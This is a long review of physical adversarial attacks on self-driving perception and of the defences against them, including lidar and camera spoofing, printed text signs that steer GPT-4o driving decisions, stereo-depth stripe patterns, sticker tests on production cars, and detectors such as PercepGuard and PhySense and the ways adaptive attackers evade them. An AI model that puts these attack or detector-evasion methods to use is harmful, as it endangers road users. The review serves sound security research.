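Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed an object to mislead both sensors. This is possible because an object's shape affects both the camera image and where the lidar's pulses reflect. The researchers 3D-printed such an object and recorded it with real cameras and lidars, and the attack still worked on those recordings.

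The crashes in this study occurred in a separate simulation. The study used the printed object to test the effect on perception, and the simulator to test what a vehicle does after perception fails. As with the road patch, the study provides evidence for each step but not for the whole sequence on a real car.

Sensor fusion therefore protects best against an attacker who can reach only one sensor, such as one who uses a spoofing device on the lidar. A printed object is in front of every sensor on the car, but its shape has to satisfy the constraints for attacking two sensors at once, which should leave fewer workable designs than attacking either one separately.

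### Signs that a model can read

A sign can mislead a multimodal language model without any hidden pattern, because the model reads the words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs with short messages such as "PROCEED ONWARD". Without using the models' weights, their software proposed messages, tried them on the target model and then searched for effective colours.

Burbano and colleagues' best-known driving result is an 81.8% attack success rate on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about a road scene before choosing an action. They used DriveLM's questions but had GPT-4o answer them, using recorded road photographs with the signs added by software. An attempt succeeded if the model named the action that the attacker wanted, such as turning left when it should have braked. The test did not involve a moving vehicle, and newer models may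 respond differently.

The researchers then printed signs and tested them with a small robot car. A second robot blocked its path, so the correct answer was to stop, and the attack succeeded if the model answered "proceed". The researchers photographed the scene with the robot car's camera, varying the light and the positions of the sign and the other robot. The published success rates are based on the model's answers to these photographs, although the paper describes the result as closed-loop. The paper doesn't report speeds, distances or the number of photographs.

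| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New road photographs, sign added by software | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the robot ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The first row uses photographs that were not used to design the signs, and GPT-4o did no better on them than on the originals. The results for InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, are much weaker than they first appear. On the road photographs, it chose the attacker's action a third of the time with no sign present. The sign added 18 percentage points, and the paper reports a spread of about 15 points either way on both figures.

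For the robot tests without an attack, Burbano and colleagues removed the signs. A sign with harmless words would have been a better control, because it would have separated the effect of the message from the effect of an unfamiliar object. With GPT-4o, the results with and without the attack differ so much that the message is the likely cause. In one case, the model generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

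### Why words survive printing

Printed words keep their meaning when the ink fades or the camera moves, unlike the pattern on an adversarial patch. Vision-language models also learn to read text in many fonts, colours and lighting conditions, so an attack that uses printed words is robust mainly because of the model's training.

The tests support this explanation. In DriveLM scenes where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, signs in plain colours such as black on white succeeded with GPT-4o in 66% of cases. Optimising the colours raised this to 84%. With optimised colours but words picked at random from the researchers' list, the rate was 58%. Most of the effect therefore remains without optimised colours. They mattered more in a drone-landing task, where they raised success from 26% to 73%.

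Requiring attackers to use one design for many views also reduced their success only a little. In the landing task, messages tailored to each image succeeded 84% of the time, and one fixed message succeeded 73%. On new images, the tailored messages succeeded 48% of the time and the fixed message 71%. Simulated rain hardly changed the fixed message's success rate with GPT-4o.

An ordinary adversarial patch did much worse in the same task. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and only 40% of the time when enlarged to 64% of the image. The comparison isn't exact, because the patch targeted a different model.

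Text still has to be large enough to read. With the formula used earlier for stop signs and a focal length of 1,200 pixels, letters 20 centimetres tall at 30 metres appear only

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1200}{30} = 8 \text{ pixels}$$

tall, which is close to illegible. People can read the sign as well, and may remove it. Burbano and colleagues got GPT-4o to follow signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which fewer bystanders might understand.

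The attack also works only on a system that treats text in the scene as guidance. An object detector that looks for vehicles and pedestrians doesn't follow written instructions such as "PROCEED ONWARD". But removing a system's ability to read isn't an easy fix, because a self-driving car may need to understand temporary signs and people directing traffic.

### Stripes and stereo depth

Two cameras can measure distance without a lidar. Software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures the horizontal shift between them, called the disparity. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, a point with disparity $d$ is at a distance of

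$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

Repeated patterns make it hard to tell which points in the two images match. Suppose the focal length $f$ is 1,200 pixels and the cameras are 0.3 metres apart. An object 9 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and get a disparity of 50 or 30 pixels. It would then place the object at 7.2 or 12 metres.

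One fixed pattern can keep causing this error as the car approaches, even though the change in apparent size often makes adversarial patches fail. At 4.5 metres, the true disparity and the stripe spacing have both doubled, to 80 and 20 pixels. A mismatch by one stripe then gives a disparity of 100 pixels and an estimated distance of 3.6 metres, again 80% of the true distance.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes tests in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. According to the announcement, the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, but it is unclear whether a car actually braked.

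The team used simulations and a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test facility, and found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement doesn't include distances, speeds, the number of trials or success rates. The researchers will present the paper in November. Projected light is less visible in daylight, so the brightness of the test site matters.

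The researchers say that a small pattern can be enough, but an earlier study, *DepthVanish* (Xing et al., 2025), shows that this depends on the pattern. Repeating a design inside a small patch had almost no effect. The software put the patch at 7.1 metres when it was 7 metres away. A patch with a more carefully structured layout worked against two stereo models. Xing and colleagues report that it also worked in real conditions on the Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera.

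Two other groups tested physical patterns with equipment closer to a car's. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used a wheeled robot with cameras 1.8 metres above the ground, about as high as they would be on an SUV. The robot had no lidar, so the researchers also used stereo software to estimate the true depth, and any error in that estimate affects the measured success of the attack. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole object with a texture that makes it blend into the background in the depth map. The study reports missed obstacles and faulty planned paths, which would be more dangerous than a false stop, although a faulty path does not necessarily lead to a collision.

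Unlike most adversarial patterns, stripes also occur by accident. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida work, points out that an ordinary fence can cause the same error. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix the problem even if nobody attacks a car this way.

### What a prepared test site leaves out

Physical tests can reveal difficulties that a simulation's designers didn't think to include. Outdoors, sunlight reflecting off a street light misled one version of the lidar researchers' tracking software. In the Camry trials, the same injected attack caused five frontal crashes and five sideways ones because of small differences in timing. Real equipment also has the manufacturer's safety features, which outsiders often can't reproduce exactly in a simulator.

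Testing at a prepared site also removes difficulties that an attacker would face on a public road, where a lorry could block the attacker's view or the target could change lanes. The lidar researchers chose a straight, flat road and knew which car was coming and when. The Camry drove on a rarely used dead-end road, with boxes in place only when no other vehicle was in sight. Nobody in these experiments was trying to stop the attack, but a driver who noticed the car drifting might grab the wheel.

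If the Camry trials were independent, ten collisions in ten attempts would be consistent with a true collision rate as low as about 74%, at the 95% confidence level. That range applies only to the same car on the same road. Ten more runs there would narrow the range but would not show whether the attack works in rain or on a different model.

Test sites can also make attacks look weaker than they are. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues kept the Autoware car to 5 km/h in the crash test to avoid damaging the facilities, and the road limited them to 15 km/h in the false-wall test. Safety rules and the available space determined these speeds, not any failure of the attack at higher speeds. A longer test track would let them repeat the crash test at 60 km/h with the software in control.

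## Tests on commercial vehicles and the record from public roads

Outsiders can rarely inspect the software in a production car, so they usually optimise an attack pattern against a public model and hope that it also misleads the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried this with three published attacks on four recent cars. Only 2 of the 30 combinations they tested worked. The group includes everyone who worked on the earlier simulations of stop signs and braking distance.

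### Four cars on the roof of a car park

The four cars come from a list of five: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they are identified only as C1 to C4. Each car reads traffic signs with a camera and shows them to the driver. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

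All three attacks use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. RP2 produced the 2018 stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, while SIB dates from 2019 and FTE from 2022. The original teams had not released their code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Against the models used to design them, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5% of the time for RP2 (published rate 63.5%), 84.5% for SIB (60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (98.8%). Errors in the rebuilding are therefore unlikely to explain why the attacks failed on real cars.

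The researchers optimised each attack once against YOLO v5 and once against Faster R-CNN. On sunny afternoons, they drove each car towards the altered signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times per design. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a 25 mph limit as it passed the sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

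| Attack | Optimised on | Published rate on other models | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
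| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates are mostly the share of individual frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the new rate is the share of whole drives in which the car never displayed it. The new rate would be lower even if the detectors were equally easy to fool, so the gap doesn't measure how much better commercial detectors are.

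The published rates also did not predict which attacks would work. RP2 fooled C2 despite having the lowest rate. FTE had the highest rate but fooled none of the cars, although its creators had reported success on an unnamed production car.

Three failures in three runs of a combination are consistent with a true success rate as high as 63%. The 84 failed runs across 28 combinations are better evidence that reliable attacks are rare, though repeated runs with the same car and sign aren't fully independent.

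Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The true share could be much smaller, because this figure counts every vehicle sold by all five brands, including the brand they didn't test and models that may run different software.

The two successes removed a sign from the driver's display. The study didn't test whether any car would fail to brake.

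### How a car remembers a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues think one major reason for the failures may be a design they call spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car passes it. An ordinary tracker usually discards its record of an object within about three seconds.

To test for this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, and took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did.

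To hide a sign from a car with this memory, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas making the car see a false sign takes only one success.

But memory doesn't explain the results. C1 resisted all six stop-sign designs even though it has no lasting memory. Both successful attacks were on C2, which keeps a detected sign in memory for at least a minute. The scoring may have helped C1, since even a brief display of the sign seems to count as a failed attack. During the successful attacks, C2's detector must have missed the altered signs almost continuously, or its memory would have kept them on the display. Differences between the detectors may therefore matter as much as memory, but outsiders can't measure them without access to the software.

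### A success rate for the whole approach

Most researchers can't borrow four cars, so Wang, Xie and colleagues propose a formula that estimates the effect of memory from tests on public models. Suppose the detector can first find a clean sign at distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$, and the system needs a time $t$ to register a sign. Divide $d$ into $n$ equal bands, and let $f_i$ be the share of frames in band $i$ in which the attack works. The chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach is then

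$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

The exponent is the number of chances the car has to register the sign in each band. For a false sign, the attacker needs only one success:

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

If an attack works in half of the frames and the car has five chances to register the sign, hiding a real sign succeeds 3% of the time and showing a false one succeeds 97% of the time.

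The paper includes a proof that, at equal frame rates, making a false sign register is at least as easy as hiding a real one. The proof requires the car to spend exactly the time $t$ in each band, but the result holds whenever the sign is in view for at least $t$. Let $m = d/(vt)$ be the total number of chances and $\bar f$ the average of the $f_i$. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so SysHA is at most $\bar f^{\,m}$, and the chance that a false sign never registers is at most $(1-\bar f)^m$. If $m \ge 1$, these two bounds sum to at most 1, so SysAA is at least as large as SysHA.

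The next table gives the hiding formula's results for printed stop signs that the researchers filmed outdoors, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and registration times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Other models, per frame | Other models, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
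| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Like the earlier simulations, the formula treats each chance to detect a sign as independent, so if misses come in long runs, it understates the attacker's probability of hiding the sign.

It also counts a late detection as a failed attack. In the white-box test, RP2 has a low score largely because the detector found the altered sign in 90% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. At 30 mph, the car needs 15 metres to brake, so a detection that close comes too late. If the system needs one second to register a sign, the formula gives RP2 about a 15% chance of success at 30 mph over the whole approach. Counting only distances beyond 15 metres raises this to about 85%. The chance would be much lower if the system registered signs faster.

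The formula also suggests that the slow speed of the car-park tests made the sign harder to hide. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide it for the whole approach about 9% of the time at the lower speed and 68% at the higher one. The 6.67% rate may therefore understate how often the same stickers would succeed at ordinary road speeds.

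### Production cars that responded to false information

The SIB attack scores 64.2% when it shows a false sign to models not used in its design, and 12.4% when it hides a real sign from them. The older tests on production cars are consistent with this difference, since their striking results came from making a car detect something false.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. Three other studies received more attention: Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), and *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues.

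| Study | System tested | What the researchers presented | What the system did | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Tesla Autopilot, 2018 software | Small stickers at an intersection | Steered into the oncoming lane | No known change to lane keeping |
| McAfee | 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X with a Mobileye camera | Tape on a 35 mph sign | Read 85 mph, and a car began to accelerate | A newer Mobileye camera resisted in limited tests |
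| Nassi and colleagues | Tesla Model X, two hardware versions | False stop sign on a billboard, projected pedestrian | Stopped or braked | No known fix |
| Nassi and colleagues | Mobileye 630 driver-assistance unit | False road signs on a billboard or from a projector | Gave the driver false notifications | No known fix |

Researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab tried both to hide a lane line and to create a false one. To hide a line on a real road, they needed markings so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice them, and they concluded that the lane recognition was robust. Small stickers were enough to create a false lane. The researchers suggest that training on broken and partly covered lines made the system good at recognising incomplete lanes, which may also have made it mistake a few marks for a lane.

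Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time. It had already fixed the separate software vulnerability that gave Tencent control of the steering, but that fix would not stop a car from following stickers on the road.

McAfee's researchers started with adversarial stickers designed on their own classifier, then removed them one by one. A single strip of black tape about two inches long was enough to make the camera read the 3 on a 35 mph sign as an 8. The car accelerated only if the driver engaged the first version of a particular cruise-control feature, and the test driver braked well before it reached 85 mph. Fortune (2020) reports that McAfee didn't consider the problem a serious risk to motorists.

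Tesla and Mobileye had no plans to fix the existing cameras. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera misread none of the signs in McAfee's limited tests, and the newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras. The improvement therefore seems to have come with new hardware, which left older cars vulnerable.

Nassi and colleagues used ordinary pictures of signs and people. It isn't clear how long an image had to appear. Their project page gives 0.125 seconds for the stop sign that halted the Tesla, while Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives 0.42 seconds for reliable results on the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye unit.

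The Tesla braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid object. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla preferred an unnecessary stop to the risk of hitting a real person. WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* quotes Tesla's reply, in which the company repeated that Autopilot requires an attentive driver.

Attacks that use tape or pictures of real signs, like those that use printed words, don't depend on fine details. These tests show that production cars could act on false information, but not that optimised patterns work well against them.

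### Current cars and the manufacturers' replies

The study by Wang, Xie and colleagues appears to be the latest published test of optimised patterns on production cars, and no one appears to have published a test of such a pattern on a working robotaxi. Most of the evidence on current systems therefore comes from the companies that build them.

In February 2026, a journalist asked Mobileye about the printed commands that had misled GPT-4o in research tests. Mobileye replied that such an attack would matter only if a single vision-language model did all of the sensing and control (Ismail, 2026, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*). An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car yet relied solely on such a model.

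Mobileye says its system compares several sources of information. In its example, the system decides whether to brake by effectively taking a vote among a camera, a radar and a lidar. A rule like this could stop a car from braking for a projected pedestrian, because neither the radar nor the lidar should detect a body. It would help less with a false speed limit, since a radar can't detect the number on a sign.

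For signs, Mobileye relies partly on maps built from other cars' data. If a sign is new and other drivers haven't followed it, the system gives it less weight. This should work best on busy roads that many Mobileye cars have already travelled. Genuine temporary signs are also new, so the company has to balance resisting false signs against obeying real ones. Mobileye didn't provide test results showing how well its system does either.

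Tesla's argument about attentive drivers doesn't apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. A robotaxi has to rely on its own checks, possibly with help from remote staff.

### Interference and failures on public roads

People interfere with driverless cars, but the known methods are crude. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In September 2025, a late-night crowd in the same city surrounded and climbed on Waymo robotaxis. Three of the cars stalled, and police had to clear a path (Wang, 2025, *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco as people climb*).

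In July 2026, police in Los Angeles arrested a man who had climbed onto a Waymo at a busy intersection and torn out some of its parts. International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* also reports that people set several Waymos on fire during unrest in the city the previous year.

Other failures happened without an attack on the car. In June 2026, Waymo recalled the software on nearly 4,000 vehicles after several incidents, including one in which a car drove through cones into a motorway construction zone. Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life* cites regulatory filings that list seven incidents on Bay Area roads in one day.

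The following month, Waymos with flat batteries blocked San Francisco streets for hours after the Fourth of July fireworks, and two caught fire after driving over fireworks in the road. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) also reports that the previous December, many of the company's cars were disabled by a power cut when the traffic lights went out.

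None of these reports mentions an optimised adversarial pattern. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using one maliciously against a vehicle on a public road.

### What an empty record can show

The meaning of an empty record depends on how likely anyone would be to recognise an attack. If attackers made $N$ attempts and each had an independent probability $q$ of detection and public reporting, the chance of seeing no reports would be

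$$(1-q)^N.$$

If each attempt had a 1% chance of being detected and reported, there would still be about a 5% chance of having no reports after 300 attempts. If the chance were 50%, it would be unlikely to have no reports after only five.

Attacks that cause serious crashes are probably closer to the second case, because investigators would examine the scene and any recordings, and a printed pattern might still be there. The empty record is therefore reasonable evidence that optimised patterns aren't a common cause of serious crashes.

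The record from public roads is much less informative about minor effects. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but not needless stops that cause no crash. A driver whose car brakes for no obvious reason may just blame the software. A false sign on a hacked billboard can vanish in under a second, and Nassi and colleagues say it leaves no evidence at the scene.

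Few people may have tried such attacks. The researchers suggested extortion, terrorism or mischief as possible motives, but also argued in January 2020, as Security Affairs reported, that attackers had held back because earlier methods risked exposing them. Anyone who just wants to stop a robotaxi can use a traffic cone, which takes no knowledge of neural networks. We would therefore expect an empty record whether or not optimised patterns work on these cars, so we can infer very little from it about how vulnerable they are.

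## Physical constraints as a defence

People who say that physics protects driving systems may mean that physical limits weaken attacks, that attacks break physical laws in ways a car can detect, or that engineers can make a model robust by training it only against attacks that could happen on a road. The evidence for these three claims differs a lot.

### Weaker attacks

Physical limits weaken many attacks. For example, when Schumann and colleagues required the attacker's path to be drivable, most of the rise in prediction error disappeared. Daylight can also weaken attacks. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that patterns from a screen or projector often failed outdoors during the day, so they tested the patterns in garages and on roads in the evening.

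But an attacker can wait for dark, and some other limits, such as patch size, protect much less. In digital tests, *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) used patches to make YOLO v3 label a car as a person. A patch covering about 2% of the image succeeded 93% of the time, and one with a ninth of that area succeeded 83% of the time.

Physical constraints make attacks harder but don't reliably limit the damage. A better search can recover much of the lost effect, as AdvDO's did.

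### Comparing an object's motion with its label

A patch can make a detector label a car as a person, but the car still moves like a car. PercepGuard, built by Man and colleagues, checks for this mismatch. The detector labels each object, and the tracker records the position, height and width of a box around it in each frame. A small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its earlier inputs, processes these boxes frame by frame and assigns its own label from their shape and movement alone. If the two labels differ after enough frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

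The network needed about five frames to recognise an object. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but their videos have five frames a second, so the five frames covered about a second of driving. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, so the network might need more than five frames to recognise it at 30 frames a second.

PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects in real driving videos and 8% in CARLA. On the real videos, it caught nearly every attack by attackers who didn't know about it. Adaptive attackers, who design the patch to change the bounding box as well as the label, evaded detection more often. With the largest patch, the detection rate fell from 100% to 86%.

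The adaptive attack works because a car travelling ahead at the victim's speed barely moves in the image, much like a pedestrian in front of a stopped car. The attacker then only needs to make the car's bounding box tall and narrow to pass it off as a pedestrian. The victim's own speed distinguishes the two cases, because no pedestrian keeps up with a car at 30 mph. Man and colleagues added this speed and the object's relative speed to the network's inputs, and the system then caught 99% of adaptive attacks in CARLA.

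The 86% came from real videos and the 99% from simulated ones, so the speeds may not explain all of the rise. The results within the simulation are more informative, where detection fell to 85% when the attacker could also falsify the victim's speed sensor, and to 73% when the attacker could falsify the lidar as well. Falsifying the speed sensor is difficult because the attacker's equipment has to be within a few centimetres of the car.

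In road tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. But it can only check objects that the detector has found, so if an attack hides a stop sign or a pedestrian, there is no track to examine. PercepGuard also can't use motion to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, because neither moves.

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attacks on a related check need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. This seriously hinders an attacker who must keep the change faint, but it matters less for one using a printed patch, who can already use the full range from black to white.

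### Adding size, texture and relations

PhySense uses more evidence than motion. It estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera images, then measures the object's size and surface texture. A neural network classifies its behaviour, such as turning or stopping. Hand-written rules identify interactions, such as one vehicle following another at a matched speed. PhySense then chooses the set of labels $y$ that maximises a total score:

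$$E(y) = \sum_k \big[A_k(y_k) + B_k(y_k)\big] + \sum_{(k,j)} I_{kj}(y_k, y_j).$$

$A_k$ and $B_k$ measure how well a label fits object $k$'s attributes and behaviour, and $I_{kj}$ measures how well the labels of two interacting objects fit together. If other traffic follows an object as it would follow a car, the score for "car" rises even when a patch disguises the object. If PhySense's label differs from the detector's, PhySense treats the difference as an attack and can supply a corrected label.

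On three datasets of recorded or simulated driving, PhySense detected more than 99% of attacks and supplied the right label about 98% of the time. Its false-alarm rate was about 5% on two datasets and zero on the third. It took 0.037 seconds on average, and running it in a simulator changed the car's path by less than 3 centimetres on average. The published error rates don't fully agree. On nuScenes, the paper reports a correction rate of 98.3%, but also that PhySense and the detector both mislabelled 5.4% of objects.

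Size mattered more than motion. When Yu and colleagues removed size from the evidence and retrained the system, the share of correct labels fell to 70%. Removing behaviour reduced it to 83%, and removing texture or interactions reduced it to just under 90%.

Yu and colleagues also recorded 8.6 hours of driving video from a Tesla Model 3, including printed, displayed and projected patterns on other vehicles. The results were slightly worse than on the datasets because passing traffic sometimes blocked the camera's view. They ran their own detector on the video afterwards, so the tests don't show how Tesla's software would respond.

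When a rival team retested PercepGuard on their own data, it detected 96% of attacks but raised false alarms for 23% of objects, compared with 5% in the original PercepGuard paper. The team attributes many of these alarms to a bias towards the label "vehicle". A rival's results deserve some caution, but a false-alarm rate can clearly change a lot with the data.

Yu and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on PhySense. Only 12% of the patterns designed to disrupt its texture and behaviour analysis got past it even once, and only 7% of those designed using its final output did. An attack on its memory of earlier frames never succeeded.

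These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Gradients can't be calculated through some steps in PhySense, so Yu and colleagues attacked it with a slower trial-and-error search, which often got stuck. An attacker could replace those steps with smooth approximations and use gradients instead. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough time and computing power could still defeat the system.

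### Solid objects and the car's own motion

A lidar pulse normally stops at the first solid surface it hits. If the lidar reports a car 25 metres ahead but many pulses pass through the same space and reach the road behind it, the car can't be solid. In 2020, Jiachen Sun and colleagues proposed a check that counts the pulses that travelled through each detected box and rejects the object if there are too many.

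The attacker can respond by adding enough false points to fill the box. For a lidar with pulses 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the back of a car at 25 metres covers about 180 pulse directions. The roadside device that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested added about 1,000 false points at a similar distance, though only to an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. The check also accepts any real object, including the cardboard boards that made a parked Tesla seem to move.

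SAVIOR, another system from 2020, checks the victim's own motion. A system of this type uses the steering and throttle commands and a model of the vehicle to predict the next sensor reading. It then measures the gap $r_t$ between the prediction and the reading. Because one large gap could be noise, a common method adds up the gaps over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - b).$$

The allowance $b$ covers normal error, and the system raises an alarm if $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. A false GPS reading that shifts the car's reported position two metres sideways in a tenth of a second will usually trigger the alarm.

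An attacker can stay within the allowance by shifting the reported position gradually. Suppose $b$ is 5 centimetres, and the attacker shifts the position by a further 4 centimetres at each reading, 10 times a second. If each prediction starts from the last reported position and sensor noise is small, the total never grows, yet the position drifts by 40 centimetres a second. Comparing several sensors makes this attack harder. Man and colleagues say SAVIOR does this, but needs sophisticated physical models. These checks don't detect an adversarial patch that makes the car misread a sign, because the car's motion still matches its commands.

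### A detector for disturbed cameras

The detector in *AD²* looks for inconsistencies between images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. One part of the network compares the camera views, and another compares the two moments. The detector then labels the input as normal or as one of the three disturbances that Sahu and colleagues used against Transfuser and Interfuser.

The network made no errors on 4,450 test samples and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. But it had been trained on the same three disturbances in the same simulator, on a different route. Results from other methods in the study suggest that new attacks would be harder to detect. Two methods trained only on normal images detected every blurred image but couldn't distinguish faint ghost objects from normal scenes. Sahu and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker, but they argue that one would need acoustic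 or electromagnetic signals too precise to produce easily.

| System | Attacks detected | Adaptive attacks | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Nearly all | 86% to 99% detected | 5% to 8% of objects | About five frames |
| PhySense | Over 99% | Up to 12% of patterns got through at least once | 0% to 5% | 0.037 seconds per input |
| AD² | 100% of three known types | Not tested | 0 of 1,780 normal samples | 0.16 milliseconds per sample |

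Checks for physical consistency can therefore expose some attacks. The evidence is strongest for attacks that change a moving object's label, and much weaker for hidden objects and for attackers who know exactly which check they must pass.

### False alarms and the attacker's window

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a check that runs 10 times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. It would raise

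$$36{,}000 \times 0.01 = 360$$

false alarms an hour, far too many for the car to brake each time. Even AD²'s perfect score doesn't rule out such a problem. Zero false alarms in 1,780 independent samples are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, which at 20 frames a second would still mean about 120 false alarms an hour.

The system can instead wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would happen about once in 30 years of continuous driving. But the cause of a false alarm, such as an oddly shaped trailer, often stays in view. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another at the next check, the 360 false alarms an hour form about 72 runs, about 30 of which last at least five checks.

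Waiting for 30 alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every nine hours, but it would give the attacker three seconds before the car reacted. A car at 30 mph travels 40 metres in that time. In the simulated road-patch attacks on OpenPilot, the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average. An attacker who knew the rule could also pause the attack briefly to reset the count.

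Most alarms would still be false because attacks are rare. If one driving hour in 100,000 included an attack and the system caught every attack, only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real. The car should therefore respond mildly, for example by slowing down or relying more on another sensor. If it made an emergency stop, an attacker could stop the car just by triggering an alarm.

### A filter after the planner

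A filter between the planner and the controls checks the proposed path instead of the images. It first uses the bicycle model to calculate the steering and acceleration the path requires, and rejects the path if the car couldn't produce them or if they would exceed a limit on tyre grip. It then moves an outline of the car along the path and checks whether the outline hits an obstacle or crosses the edge of the road. If the path fails either check, the car can use the planner's next choice or brake.

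The planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked had no such filter, and adding one might have prevented many of the collisions, depending on how the filter locates obstacles. If a patch makes the car ahead seem farther away and the filter relies on the same camera model, it will approve the path to the collision. Radar or lidar would give the filter a separate measurement of the distance. The GPS rules that blocked steering attacks in simulation also relied on a separate measurement, because a patch on the road doesn't affect GPS.

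Many harmful paths are also physically ordinary. Moving 3.5 metres into the oncoming lane over three seconds requires a peak sideways acceleration of only about 1.6 m/s², the same as a normal lane change. The collision check may also accept this path if the oncoming lane is empty at that moment. A needless stop also passes this check, because the planned path ends before it reaches anything.

Strict rules create other problems. In the AdvDO tests, the rule-based planner never left the road because it always followed the centre of its lane. But it collided more often than the optimising planner did, and Cao and colleagues attribute this to its being unable to dodge oncoming traffic. If a filter's safety margins are too wide, they could make a vehicle stop permanently, as roadside boxes did in Apollo and Autoware.

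### Training against realistic attacks

In adversarial training, engineers attack a model while it is learning and adjust it to resist those attacks. For a model with weights $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{P}} L(\theta, x+\delta)\Big],$$

where the average is over the training examples $x$. The engineers have to choose the feasible set $\mathcal{P}$. If they include only realistic attacks, the model doesn't have to resist inputs it will never receive, which should make training easier.

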